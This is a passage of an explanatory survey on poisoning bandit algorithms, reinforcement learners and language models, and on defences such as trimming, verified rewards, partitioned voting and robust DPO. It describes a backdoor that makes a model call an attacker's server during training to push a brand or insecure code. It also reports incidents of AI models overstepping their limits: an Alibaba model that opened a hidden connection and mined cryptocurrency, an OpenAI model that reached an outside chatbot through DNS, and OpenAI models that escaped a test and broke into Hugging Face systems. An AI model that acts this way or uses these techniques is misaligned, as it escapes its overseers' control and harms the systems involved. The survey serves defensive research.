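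Lai and colleagues had the server recommend a brand of 3D printer in this way. They tested Qwen3-8B on 103 new questions about which printer to buy. During training, the share of its answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%, while the share that mentioned the brand it had originally mentioned most often fell from 64% to 21%.

In another version, the server attached examples of code with a security flaw. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on 300 new programming tasks and counted only answers that did not call the server. The share with the flaw rose from 6% to 72% when the fine-tuning data contained 300 poisoned examples, from 6% to 52% with 100, and from 4% to 26% with 80. With no poisoned examples, the model never called the server and the share stayed at 2%. This comparison is the best evidence that the server's replies caused the change, because the reinforcement learning data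 and rewards were the same in every run. The effect was smaller in a third model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, where the share rose from 8–12% to 18–22%.

The brand recommendation did not work on Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the request as advertising and refused to copy the recommendation. The model still called the server despite its safety training. Lai and colleagues did not report testing the flawed code on this model, so it is unclear whether a less obvious request would have worked.

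### How much the attacker needs

The server in these experiments was close to ideal for the attacker. It had the correct answer to every training and test question, because they all came from public data, and it could send any other question to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than either victim. An attacker would have neither advantage against a developer who trains a leading model on private questions, so calling the server might not earn the model more reward than its own attempts.

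The attacker also needs to poison an earlier training stage and keep the server running throughout reinforcement learning. The training environment must let the model reach the internet, which a developer can prevent. Lai and colleagues consider this combination hard to achieve. They also argue that the attack is much easier to stop once developers know about it, since a reviewer looking for unusual tool calls would probably notice them. General checks were less useful. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to look for suspicious answers in a sample from training, only one of the 22 it flagged was a real case.

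## Which defences carry over from supervised learning, and which are new?

Standard defences against poisoning in supervised learning include removing outliers, using averages that a few false values cannot move far, and relying on some data known to be clean. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) lists these three and adds that attackers can often get round all of them. Another defence is to train several models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. All of these methods assume that the learner did not choose its own data, and some stop working when it does.

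### Outliers and robust averages

An outlier filter removes records that differ from the others. If a learner chooses its own data, records of a rarely tried action can look unusual because there are few of them. In the earlier example, an attacker lowered the rewards of arm A, the better arm, and the learner pulled it only about five times in 10,000 rounds. A filter that compares each record with the whole data set might remove those five records and any true ones that follow, leaving the learner with no evidence about A.

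Comparing A's records only with each other doesn't help, because the attacker lowered all of them. Suppose the attacker reduced them to 0 and then stopped. The first true reward, about 0.6, would then be the outlier, so the filter would remove the one record that could start to correct the mistake.

Robust averages have a similar problem. The median ignores extreme values, and a trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. If a fixed log contains 5,000 rewards for A, an attacker has to falsify about 2,500 of them to control the median. The online attacker has to falsify only five, or 0.05% of all the records. A defence that tolerates a small share of false records in the whole data set therefore gives little protection, because the attacker can concentrate them on one action.

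Trimming can fail even when the attacker cannot concentrate the false records. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* tested bandit algorithms over 500 rounds with five arms and let the attacker falsify the reward in a random 40% of rounds. A version of UCB with a trimmed mean had a regret of 82.5 against an attacker trained to defeat it, compared with 88.1 for ordinary UCB.

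A rough calculation shows why trimming helped so little. If 40% of an arm's recorded rewards are false and very low, only a sixth of its true rewards lie below the median of the record. With the noise in this experiment, this puts the median about 0.29 below the arm's true average. That error is larger than the best arm's lead over the second best, which averaged about 0.17 because the arms' averages were random numbers between 0 and 1.

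### Checking rewards against a trusted source

An organisation can protect a spam filter by keeping a set of emails that its own staff have labelled. The same defence for a bandit algorithm would need trusted records of the arms it avoids, but a random sample of its recent records would contain hardly any of these, so the algorithm has to choose which rewards to check.

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that can check the true reward in some rounds. The attacker sees each choice before changing the reward, as in the attacks described earlier that need little corruption. The paper's algorithm, Secure-UCB, recovers fully from any attack, and the expected number of checks grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

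Checking a small share of the rewards can be enough because the learner only has to find out which arm is best. Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, σ is 0.1, and the learner compares them using only verified rewards. It can tell them apart once the margin of error for each is below 0.05. By UCB's formula, this takes about 330 checks per arm over 10,000 rounds and about 500 over a million, so the share of rewards that the learner has to check falls from 6.6% to 0.1%.

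This defence works however much the attacker changes, but the attacker must not be able to reach the source of the verified rewards.

### Training on separate parts and voting

Voting carries over well to offline reinforcement learning. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, consider a log of many separate attempts at a task, any of which an attacker may rewrite completely. The defence has three steps:

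1. Assign each attempt to one of, say, 50 parts by a fixed calculation (a hash) on its contents. Changing one attempt then cannot move any other attempt to a different part.
2. Train a separate policy on each part.
3. In each state, take the action that most of the policies choose.

If a car's policies vote 35 to 15 for braking, the margin is 20. Adding or removing one attempt changes the data in one part, so it changes at most one vote and reduces the margin by at most 2. Braking therefore still wins after any nine such changes. Replacing an attempt counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

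This gives a certificate, which guarantees that no attack below a certain size can change the decision. That is enough for a supervised classifier, but a reinforcement learner can lose a whole game through one bad decision. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate the lowest total reward that an attack of a given size could cause. They work out which actions the attacker could make the learner take in each state, follow every resulting path, and take the lowest total reward. This assumes that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state.

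The vote is close in some states, such as when the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle. Adding up the votes from the last few states can widen the margin if the right action seldom changes from one step to the next. In tests with 50 parts, this improved the certificates for Freeway, a road-crossing game, but often did not for Breakout or a motorway-driving task.

Splitting the data also reduces coverage. If 100 attempts in a log include a rare action and the log is split into 50 parts, each part gets about two of those attempts.

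The guarantee does not extend to a learner that collects its own data. The guarantee depends on each false record affecting only one part. If the policies vote on what to do next, a false record that changes the result of the vote also changes the new data that every part receives.

### Bandit algorithms that run at different speeds

The bandit algorithm that drops an arm for good once it looks clearly worse is easy to mislead early on. Lykouris and colleagues first repair it by widening its margin of error. For an arm with n pulls, the new margin is

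√(ln(2KT/δ) / n) + C / n,

where K is the number of arms and δ is a small probability of error. C is the attacker's total change, counting the largest change to any arm in each round. The first term allows for chance, as before. The second allows for the attacker, who can move an average of n rewards by at most C/n. If C is 50, this term is 0.5 after 100 pulls but only 0.005 after 10,000.

With the wider margin, the algorithm almost never drops the best arm. But setting the margin requires knowing C in advance, and the algorithm explores for longer even if nobody attacks.

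Their main algorithm avoids both problems by running several copies of the arm-dropping algorithm at different speeds. In each round it picks one copy at random, and only that copy chooses an arm and learns from the reward. It picks copy 2 with probability 1/4, copy 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, and otherwise picks copy 1. If the attacker's total change is 64, copy 6 runs in one round out of 64 and receives about 1 of that total on average, so it learns slowly but from almost clean data.

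The fast copies make most of the early decisions, and the slow ones correct them. When a slow copy drops an arm, all the faster copies must drop it too. If a fast copy has wrongly dropped the best arm, it may end up with no arms, and the algorithm then uses an arm that a slower copy has kept.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most proportional to

Σ [K · C · ln(KT/δ) + ln T] / Δ · ln(KT/δ),

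where the sum runs over the inferior arms and Δ is each arm's gap. The algorithm does not need to know C. If there is no attack, the bound is about ln T times the usual one for UCB.

C is divided by the gap Δ because the slow copy runs in only about one round out of C. This copy needs a number of pulls proportional to 1/Δ² to reject an inferior arm, so the fast copies may pull that arm for C times as long, losing Δ each time. The total loss is proportional to C/Δ.

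Some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds. No learner can do better than guess during those rounds, and guessing loses about C/2.

### Retrying arms that look bad

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) improved the bound with a simpler algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It divides time into periods, each about four times as long as the last. At the end of each period it estimates every arm's gap, using only the rewards from that period. In the next period it chooses arms at random so that each arm's expected number of pulls is proportional to 1/gap², up to a limit.

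Even an arm that looks bad gets some pulls in every period. If an attacker makes the best arm look bad in one period, clean data in the next can restore it, and the algorithm never uses the false rewards again.

The regret is at most proportional to

K · C + Σ (ln T / Δ) · ln((K/δ) · ln T).

The extra regret caused by the attack is no longer divided by the gap. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and an attack of 100, K · C / Δ is 2,000, whereas K · C is 200. These figures leave out logarithms and constant factors, and the constants are large. With two arms and δ = 0.05, BARBAR's first period lasts about 17,000 rounds, so it would choose at random throughout the earlier 10,000-round example.

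Gupta and colleagues left open whether the factor K was necessary. Ito's bound from 2021, given earlier, implies that it is not. A square root of a product is never more than the average of the two factors, so that bound simplifies to something proportional to

(K · log T) / Δ + C.

Some loss proportional to C is unavoidable, so this dependence on the size of the attack is optimal up to a constant factor.

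Other researchers have extended the approach to learners that compare arms in pairs, learners that share information, and linear bandits. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends it to cascading bandits, which model users who read down a ranked list until an item attracts them.

### Does the attacker move before or after the choice?

These guarantees are consistent with the low-corruption attacks on bandit algorithms for two reasons. First, those attacks target algorithms such as UCB, which have no such guarantee. Second, the attackers in those studies see the learner's choice before they act, but the guarantees of Lykouris, Gupta and Ito cover only attackers who commit beforehand. Such attackers may have to prepare a change in every round, as in the earlier example. C is then proportional to T, and the guarantees allow a loss of that size.

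Random choices protect a learner only from an attacker who must decide what to corrupt before seeing the learner's choice. Suppose the fast copies in the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues have wrongly dropped the best arm. Any later pull of that arm must come from a slow copy, so an attacker who sees the pull can falsify exactly the rewards that would have corrected the mistake.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how much harder it is to defend against an attacker who sees which arm the learner chose. The table gives the best regret bounds they report, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. For this attacker, C counts only changes to the rewards of the chosen arms.

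| | Attacker commits first | Attacker sees the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Learner knows a limit on C | K · log T / Δ + C | K · log T / Δ + K · C |
| Learner does not know C | K · log² T / Δ + C | √(K · T) + K · C² |

An example explains the extra factor K in the first row. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the attacker can change rewards by a total of 100. An attacker who sees each choice can report 0 the first 100 times the learner pulls the good arm. The learner doesn't know which arm is good, so it may have to try every arm about 100 times, or 1,000 rounds in all. An attacker who commits before the learner chooses has to change the good arm's reward to 0 in every round, and so reaches the limit after 100 rounds.

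When the limit C on the attacker's total change is known, the learner can use the first repair by Lykouris and colleagues, which widens the margins. Wang and colleagues showed that this also works against an attacker who sees the learner's choice, because the wider margin covers the most that a total change of C can shift an average, whether the attacker acts before or after the choice.

If the learner does not know C, making it robust raises its regret even when nobody attacks. Earlier results imply that if an algorithm's regret without an attack is R, an attacker who sees the choice can make its losses grow in proportion to T with a total change proportional to R. An attacker can therefore always do this to a learner with logarithmic regret using a total change proportional to log T. If the learner accepts normal regret of order √(K · T), the attacker needs a total change proportional to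 √T instead. With two arms (K = 2), a gap of Δ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, √(K · T) is about 1,400, whereas K · log T / Δ is about 280.

For linear bandits, *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also considers an attacker who sees the learner's choice. Its regret bounds contain a term of at least C · log T.

When average rewards are fixed, a learner with low regret also avoids an inferior target arm, because always choosing that arm causes regret proportional to T, as Ma and Zhou point out. Their earlier example of two nearly equal arms shows that this protection can fail in adversarial bandit problems.

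### Robust exploration and robust offline learning

Researchers have built similar defences for reinforcement learners that make repeated attempts at a task. According to Banihashem and colleagues, these typically protect against an attacker who can corrupt a limited number of attempts in any way.

A reinforcement learner needs wider margins than a bandit algorithm, because an error in one reward also affects the values of other actions and states. Suppose a learner can stay in one state and earn the same reward at every step. If it has observed that reward n times and an attacker has changed those observations by a total of C, the average reward is wrong by up to C/n and the Q-value by up to C / (n · (1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the error in the Q-value is ten times the error in the reward. An attacker who falsifies next states can do further damage that this margin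 does not cover.

A learner that explores can shrink these errors by revisiting a state to increase n, but an offline learner is limited to the coverage in its log. Suppose the log has 10,000 records with rewards between 0 and 1, and the attacker can falsify any 100 of them.

| Records of an action | Largest possible error in its average reward |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.5 |
| 100 or fewer | The attacker decides the average |

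A cautious learner can rank each action by the low end of its margin of error. The attacker then can't make a rarely recorded action look attractive, but the learner will also ignore a rarely recorded action that is good. If every record of an action may be false, the learner can't tell from the log alone whether the action is good or the attacker made it look good.

Theory also suggests that the offline problem is harder. According to Wu and colleagues, Zhang and others proved in 2021 that robust offline learning is strictly harder than robust online learning in linear MDPs. The same work gives a robust version of least-squares value iteration, the method LSVI-UCB is based on.

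### Working backwards from the poisoned rewards

The defence by Banihashem and colleagues assumes that the attacker makes the smallest changes, measured by the sum of their squares, that put the target policy ahead by a margin ε. Such an attack leaves evidence in the data, because the actions it had to push down all end up exactly ε behind the target policy. The defence does not assume any limit on the size of the attack.

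A problem with one state illustrates the defence. Arm A is worth 0.6, arm B is worth 0.5, and the attacker wants B to beat A by 0.05. The smallest attack lowers A and raises B by 0.075 each.

| | Arm A | Arm B | Even mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Recorded reward | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.55 |

The defender sees only the recorded rewards, but knows that an attack would have subtracted the same amount from arm A's rewards as it added to arm B's. That amount could be any size, including zero. Choosing each arm half the time earns 0.55 whatever the amount, because the two changes cancel. A policy that chooses B more often than A has no lower limit on its true reward.

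For an MDP, let ψ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The true rewards R and the recorded rewards R̂ must be related by

R = R̂ + Σ α · (ψ′ − ψ†), with every α ≥ 0.

Here ψ† belongs to the target policy, and each ψ′ belongs to a policy that differs from the target in one state and trails it by exactly ε. The defender looks for the policy with the highest recorded score among those whose ψ satisfies

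Σ (ψ′ − ψ†) · ψ ≥ 0 for each such ψ′, summing over all states and actions.

This condition ensures that undoing the attack can never lower the policy's score, so its true score is at least as high as its recorded one. Standard software can find the policy efficiently.

In a chain of four states, the best policy scored 0.34 on the true rewards, the defence's policy 0.03 and the attacker's target policy −0.42. The caption assigns −0.42 to the poisoned rewards, but the paper's conclusion that the defence improves on the target makes sense only if that score is on the true rewards. The defence also did better than the target policy in two larger environments.

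Its weakness is the margin ε, which the defender has to guess. If the attacker uses a larger margin than the defender allows for, the defender concludes that nothing is wrong and adopts the target policy. If the defender allows for too large a margin, they treat genuine differences between actions as suspicious. If the recorded rewards in the example were genuine, the even mix would needlessly lose 0.025 per round. Random noise added after the attack also hides the exact ties. When the defender's guess is large enough, the defence guarantees a minimum score, but in some environments it can still do worse than the target policy.

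### Training a learner against attackers

A developer can also train a learner to cope with poisoning instead of designing the defence by hand. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a model alongside one attacker per task. The model learns each new task from the record in its input. The table shows regret over 500 rounds with five arms and 40% of rounds poisoned. In the second column, each learner faces an attacker trained to defeat that learner.

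| Learner | Trained attacker | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained against attackers | 24.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| Same model without this training | 59.4 | 27.2 | 11.5 |
| UCB with a trimmed mean | 82.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 19.1 | 8.7 |

The training helped the model against the kind of attack it was trained on, but made it worse against random changes. The attackers in the table always add the same amount to a given arm's reward. Against an attacker that responded to the learner's record, the model's regret was 88.1, about the same as for ordinary algorithms. Training against such attackers reduced it to 37.1 but raised regret without an attack to 21.3.

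The benefit was smaller when the model navigated a grid with two goals. Under attack, it earned 241 per attempt, compared with 237 for a standard policy-gradient method, although that method first needed 100 practice attempts on each grid. The approach also requires training tasks with known best actions, and it offers no guarantee against attacks unlike those in training.

### Removing the comparisons that could do most damage

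Preference data for a language model form a fixed data set, so defences from supervised learning are easier to adapt. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes a form of trimming that does not try to identify false labels. In the simple policies studied earlier, flipping a comparison changes the gradient by a fixed vector. The defender can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip could do:

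impact = β · |difference between the features of the two answers|.

A comparison's impact is the same whichever answer is labelled as preferred, so an attacker cannot change it by flipping labels. If the attacker can flip at most K labels, the defender removes the K comparisons with the highest impact. A softer version of this defence keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

In the experiments, the attacker flipped 48,000 of the 160,000 comparisons, or 30%. The KL divergence, which is 0 when two policies are identical, measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean data.

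| Attack | Defence | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the comparisons with the highest impact | None | 0.155 |
| | Remove them | 0.018 |
| | Reduce their weight | 0.064 |
| Flips the comparisons that best serve a target policy | Penalty for moving far from the original policy | 0.130 |
| | Penalty, and remove the highest-impact comparisons | 0.118 |
| | Penalty, and reduce their weight | 0.123 |

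The first attack is the best case for this defence, because the defender removes exactly the comparisons that the attacker flipped. Trimming reduced the divergence by only 9% against the second attack, which chooses its flips by direction as well as size.

The defender also has to know an upper limit on the number of flips. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the defender throws away good data. On three data sets, versions with both trimming and a penalty did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The language-model backdoors described earlier needed to poison only about 1–5% of the comparisons, below the range where this defence reliably helped. The main experiments used a simple policy on fixed text features, so they do not show how well trimming would protect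 a full language model.

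## How well do the assumed attackers match deployed systems?

The attacks on bandit algorithms and reinforcement learners that need the least tampering assume an attacker who sits between the learner and its environment, sees every action and can alter any reward. By contrast, an attacker can poison a supervised learner such as a spam filter just by sending email. Even an attack that needs only five false rewards is little threat to a company if no outsider can alter those rewards.

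Demontis and colleagues record separately what an attacker monitors and what the attacker changes. The table makes the same distinction and adds the timing.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker changes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary attack on a spam filter | Nothing inside the system | Adds emails | Before the next retraining |
| Poisoned text for a language model | Nothing inside the system | Adds documents | Before pretraining |
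| False preferences for a reward model | The prompts and answers to compare | Adds prompts and picks the worse answer | Before the reward model trains |
| Fake records for UCB (Zeng and colleagues) | Arms and rewards so far | Adds valid records for any arm | Once the learner has pulled a rival often enough |
| False rewards for a bandit algorithm (Jun and colleagues) | Every arm and true reward | Any reward, by any amount | Every round, after the choice |
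| Adaptive attack on Q-learning (Zhang and colleagues) | The environment, every step and the learner's whole table | Any reward, up to a limit | Every step |
| Backdoor that clean training strengthens (Lai and colleagues) | Public data similar to the developer's | Adds fine-tuning examples and runs a server | Before and throughout reinforcement learning |

Attacks on supervised learners can also depend on strong assumptions. Biggio and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker who knew everything about the support vector machine. But that attacker's advantage was mostly knowledge, which an outsider can sometimes make up for by training a copy of the victim on similar data, while an outsider who can't reach a bandit's or reinforcement learner's rewards has no similar substitute for that access.

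### Could the attacker do worse directly?

One objection to the attacks that alter any reward is that anyone with so much access could do more damage directly. An intruder who can rewrite a news site's clicks as they arrive may also be able to edit the front page, without waiting for an algorithm to learn from the altered clicks.

Large services handle choices and rewards on separate systems, so an intruder may gain access to the rewards but not to the program that makes the choices. Clinical trials, one of the uses that Jun and colleagues mention, could have a similar division. A clerk who enters patients' results may have no say in who gets which treatment, but could still steer later patients towards the worse one by entering false results. The learner would stay wrong after the clerk had left. The clerk is an insider, though, whereas anyone can send an email to a spam filter.

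Rewards that come from the public are a better reason to take the attacks seriously. Zhang and colleagues list clicks, purchases and time spent on an item, and for chatbots the length of a conversation or the user's mood. In their example, a chatbot compliments a user and treats the tone of the reply as its reward. A hostile user can make the chatbot record a negative reward by replying angrily, without breaking into anything.

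But users control only their own feedback, while the cheapest attacks depend on choosing exactly which rewards to falsify. In the earlier example with two arms, A has a true average of 0.6 and B has one of 0.5. Suppose each reward is a click or no click, and the attacker runs fake accounts that see the same mix of arms as everyone else but never click on A. If these accounts make up a share p of all visits, A's recorded average is

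0.6 × (1 − p),

which falls below 0.5 only if p is more than a sixth. If the accounts also click on B every time, A falls behind once p exceeds one eleventh, or about 9%. The attacker who could alter any reward had to falsify about five in 10,000 rounds, or 0.05%.

Since a deceived learner seldom retries A, a brief attack soon after the learner starts can be enough. A sixth of the visits is only 10 if the attack covers the first 60, compared with 10,000 if it covers the first 60,000.

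Zeng and colleagues assume that an attacker can add fake records for any arm. This assumption fits a review site that accepts ratings of restaurants it never recommended. It fits less well with an advertising system that counts only clicks on advertisements it has just shown, because a fake account has to wait until the system shows it the advertisement the attacker wants it to click.

The objection still partly applies to black-box attacks. Xu and Singh's attacker, for example, knows less than a white-box attacker but must still see every action and be able to change any reward.

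Outsiders have a different kind of access to a self-driving car. In an example from Demontis and colleagues, the car gets a positive reward for moving closer to its destination and a negative one for hitting another car or a guardrail, and it perceives both through its sensors. Another driver can't edit these rewards but can change the situations the car meets. The survey has a separate category for attacks that use an agent inside the environment.

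### Tay and other cases of false feedback

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider poisoning a deployed bandit algorithm or reinforcement learner. The best-documented poisoning incidents involve supervised learners, or systems whose operators have not explained the learning method.

Zhang and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay as a real example. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). A group of users soon got Tay to post racist and misogynistic remarks. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets (Wikipedia, *Tay (chatbot)*). The company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

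Peter Lee of Microsoft did not say how the attack on Tay worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Only adding the phrase to its vocabulary would be poisoning, because a program that repeats a phrase on request hasn't learned anything and will stop when people stop asking. Some of Tay's other replies may not have been learned either. Observers noticed that its answers about one online controversy were almost identical, and suspected that Microsoft had written them.

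Even if Tay did learn the offensive phrases, these accounts do not show that it learned them from rewards. If it learned them without rewards, it would resemble a language model trained on poisoned text more than a bandit algorithm given false rewards.

Mail filters provide clearer evidence that attackers falsify feedback. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The filter learns from labels, so these were attacks on a supervised learner. But like the fake accounts in the example above, the attackers could give false feedback only on what the system sent them.

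Sellers also falsify ratings. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against a company that had paid for fake Amazon reviews of a weight-loss supplement. The case was about deceiving shoppers, so it is not evidence that the reviews changed what Amazon's software learned to recommend.

ChatGPT has also been trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from the public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the updated model flattered users too much. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably contributed to the flattery. Nobody had attacked the model, but a poisoner could submit ratings too.

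Developers can overlook such changes. Lai and colleagues describe two cases, neither involving a known attacker. In the first, OpenAI traced a released model's odd behaviour to a reward signal that had gone unnoticed until a leaked system prompt drew public attention. In the second, an Alibaba model called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside machine during reinforcement learning and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. The developers' monitoring of the training missed this, but alerts from a cloud firewall revealed it.

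The lack of confirmed attacks on reinforcement learners is only weak evidence that they are safe. A company that discovers false clicks has little reason to announce it. A poisoned bandit algorithm also appears to be working normally in its own records, because it keeps choosing the arm with the best recorded rewards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether such attacks are common or very rare.

### Network access during language-model training

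The backdoor that clean reinforcement learning strengthened depends on the model being able to reach the attacker's server during training. Lai and colleagues write that training environments for models that use tools routinely allow outside connections. Prime Intellect, an AI developer, describes one where the model searches the web and loads the pages it finds.

OpenAI no longer allows live internet access during training of its most advanced models. It set out its precautions on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report on the statement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that these models train without an internet connection and that OpenAI monitors everything they generate. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically calls security staff and stops the job. One reason OpenAI gives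 for strict controls at this stage is that training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews one by one. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the models work with a stored copy of the web instead of the live web.

Without a connection to the server, the attack should fail. In Lai and colleagues' training program, if a call to the server gets no reply within 30 seconds, the attempt continues as though the model had never made the call. The call then can't improve the answer, so training does not make such calls more common. The attacker also receives none of the developer's questions.

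A stored copy of the web may still contain pages that an attacker published earlier. Such a page can't respond to new questions or send anything back to the attacker, but it could list the answers to public training questions. A model that found the page would then earn rewards for consulting it. This is speculative, since Lai and colleagues tested only a live server. Cutting the connection also doesn't protect against poison already in the training data, such as Guo and colleagues' prompts or Rando and Tramèr's false preferences.

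Isolation can also fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model training on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through the training environment's DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

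No attacker appears to have caused this, but the model's behavior was similar to what Lai and colleagues planted in their victims, which sent questions to an outside system during training. If a model does this unprompted, an attacker could skip part of the work but would still have to get the model to send its questions to the right server.

In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a security test through a different service, which the company used to fetch software packages, and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In both cases, the way out was a service that the isolated computers needed for ordinary work. Kitson reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing require outside connections. When the company told its strongest models to look for ways out of their isolated environments, some escaped through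 a series of software bugs, which led OpenAI to contribute security fixes to several open-source projects.

OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started to investigate, so the automatic stop probably matters more than the 35 seconds. Even a leak lasting several hours might not be long enough for a backdoor to spread. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, calls to the server began to increase only after about 40 training steps in Claude Haiku 4.5, and even later in Qwen3-8B. How long those steps take depends on the size of the model and the developer's computers.

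OpenAI's practice doesn't show what other developers do. Kitson reports that Anthropic has also cut live web access, but mentions this only for internal evaluations. A developer who trains a model with live search leaves open the connection the attack needs, and has to rely on clean earlier training data or on someone noticing the unusual calls.
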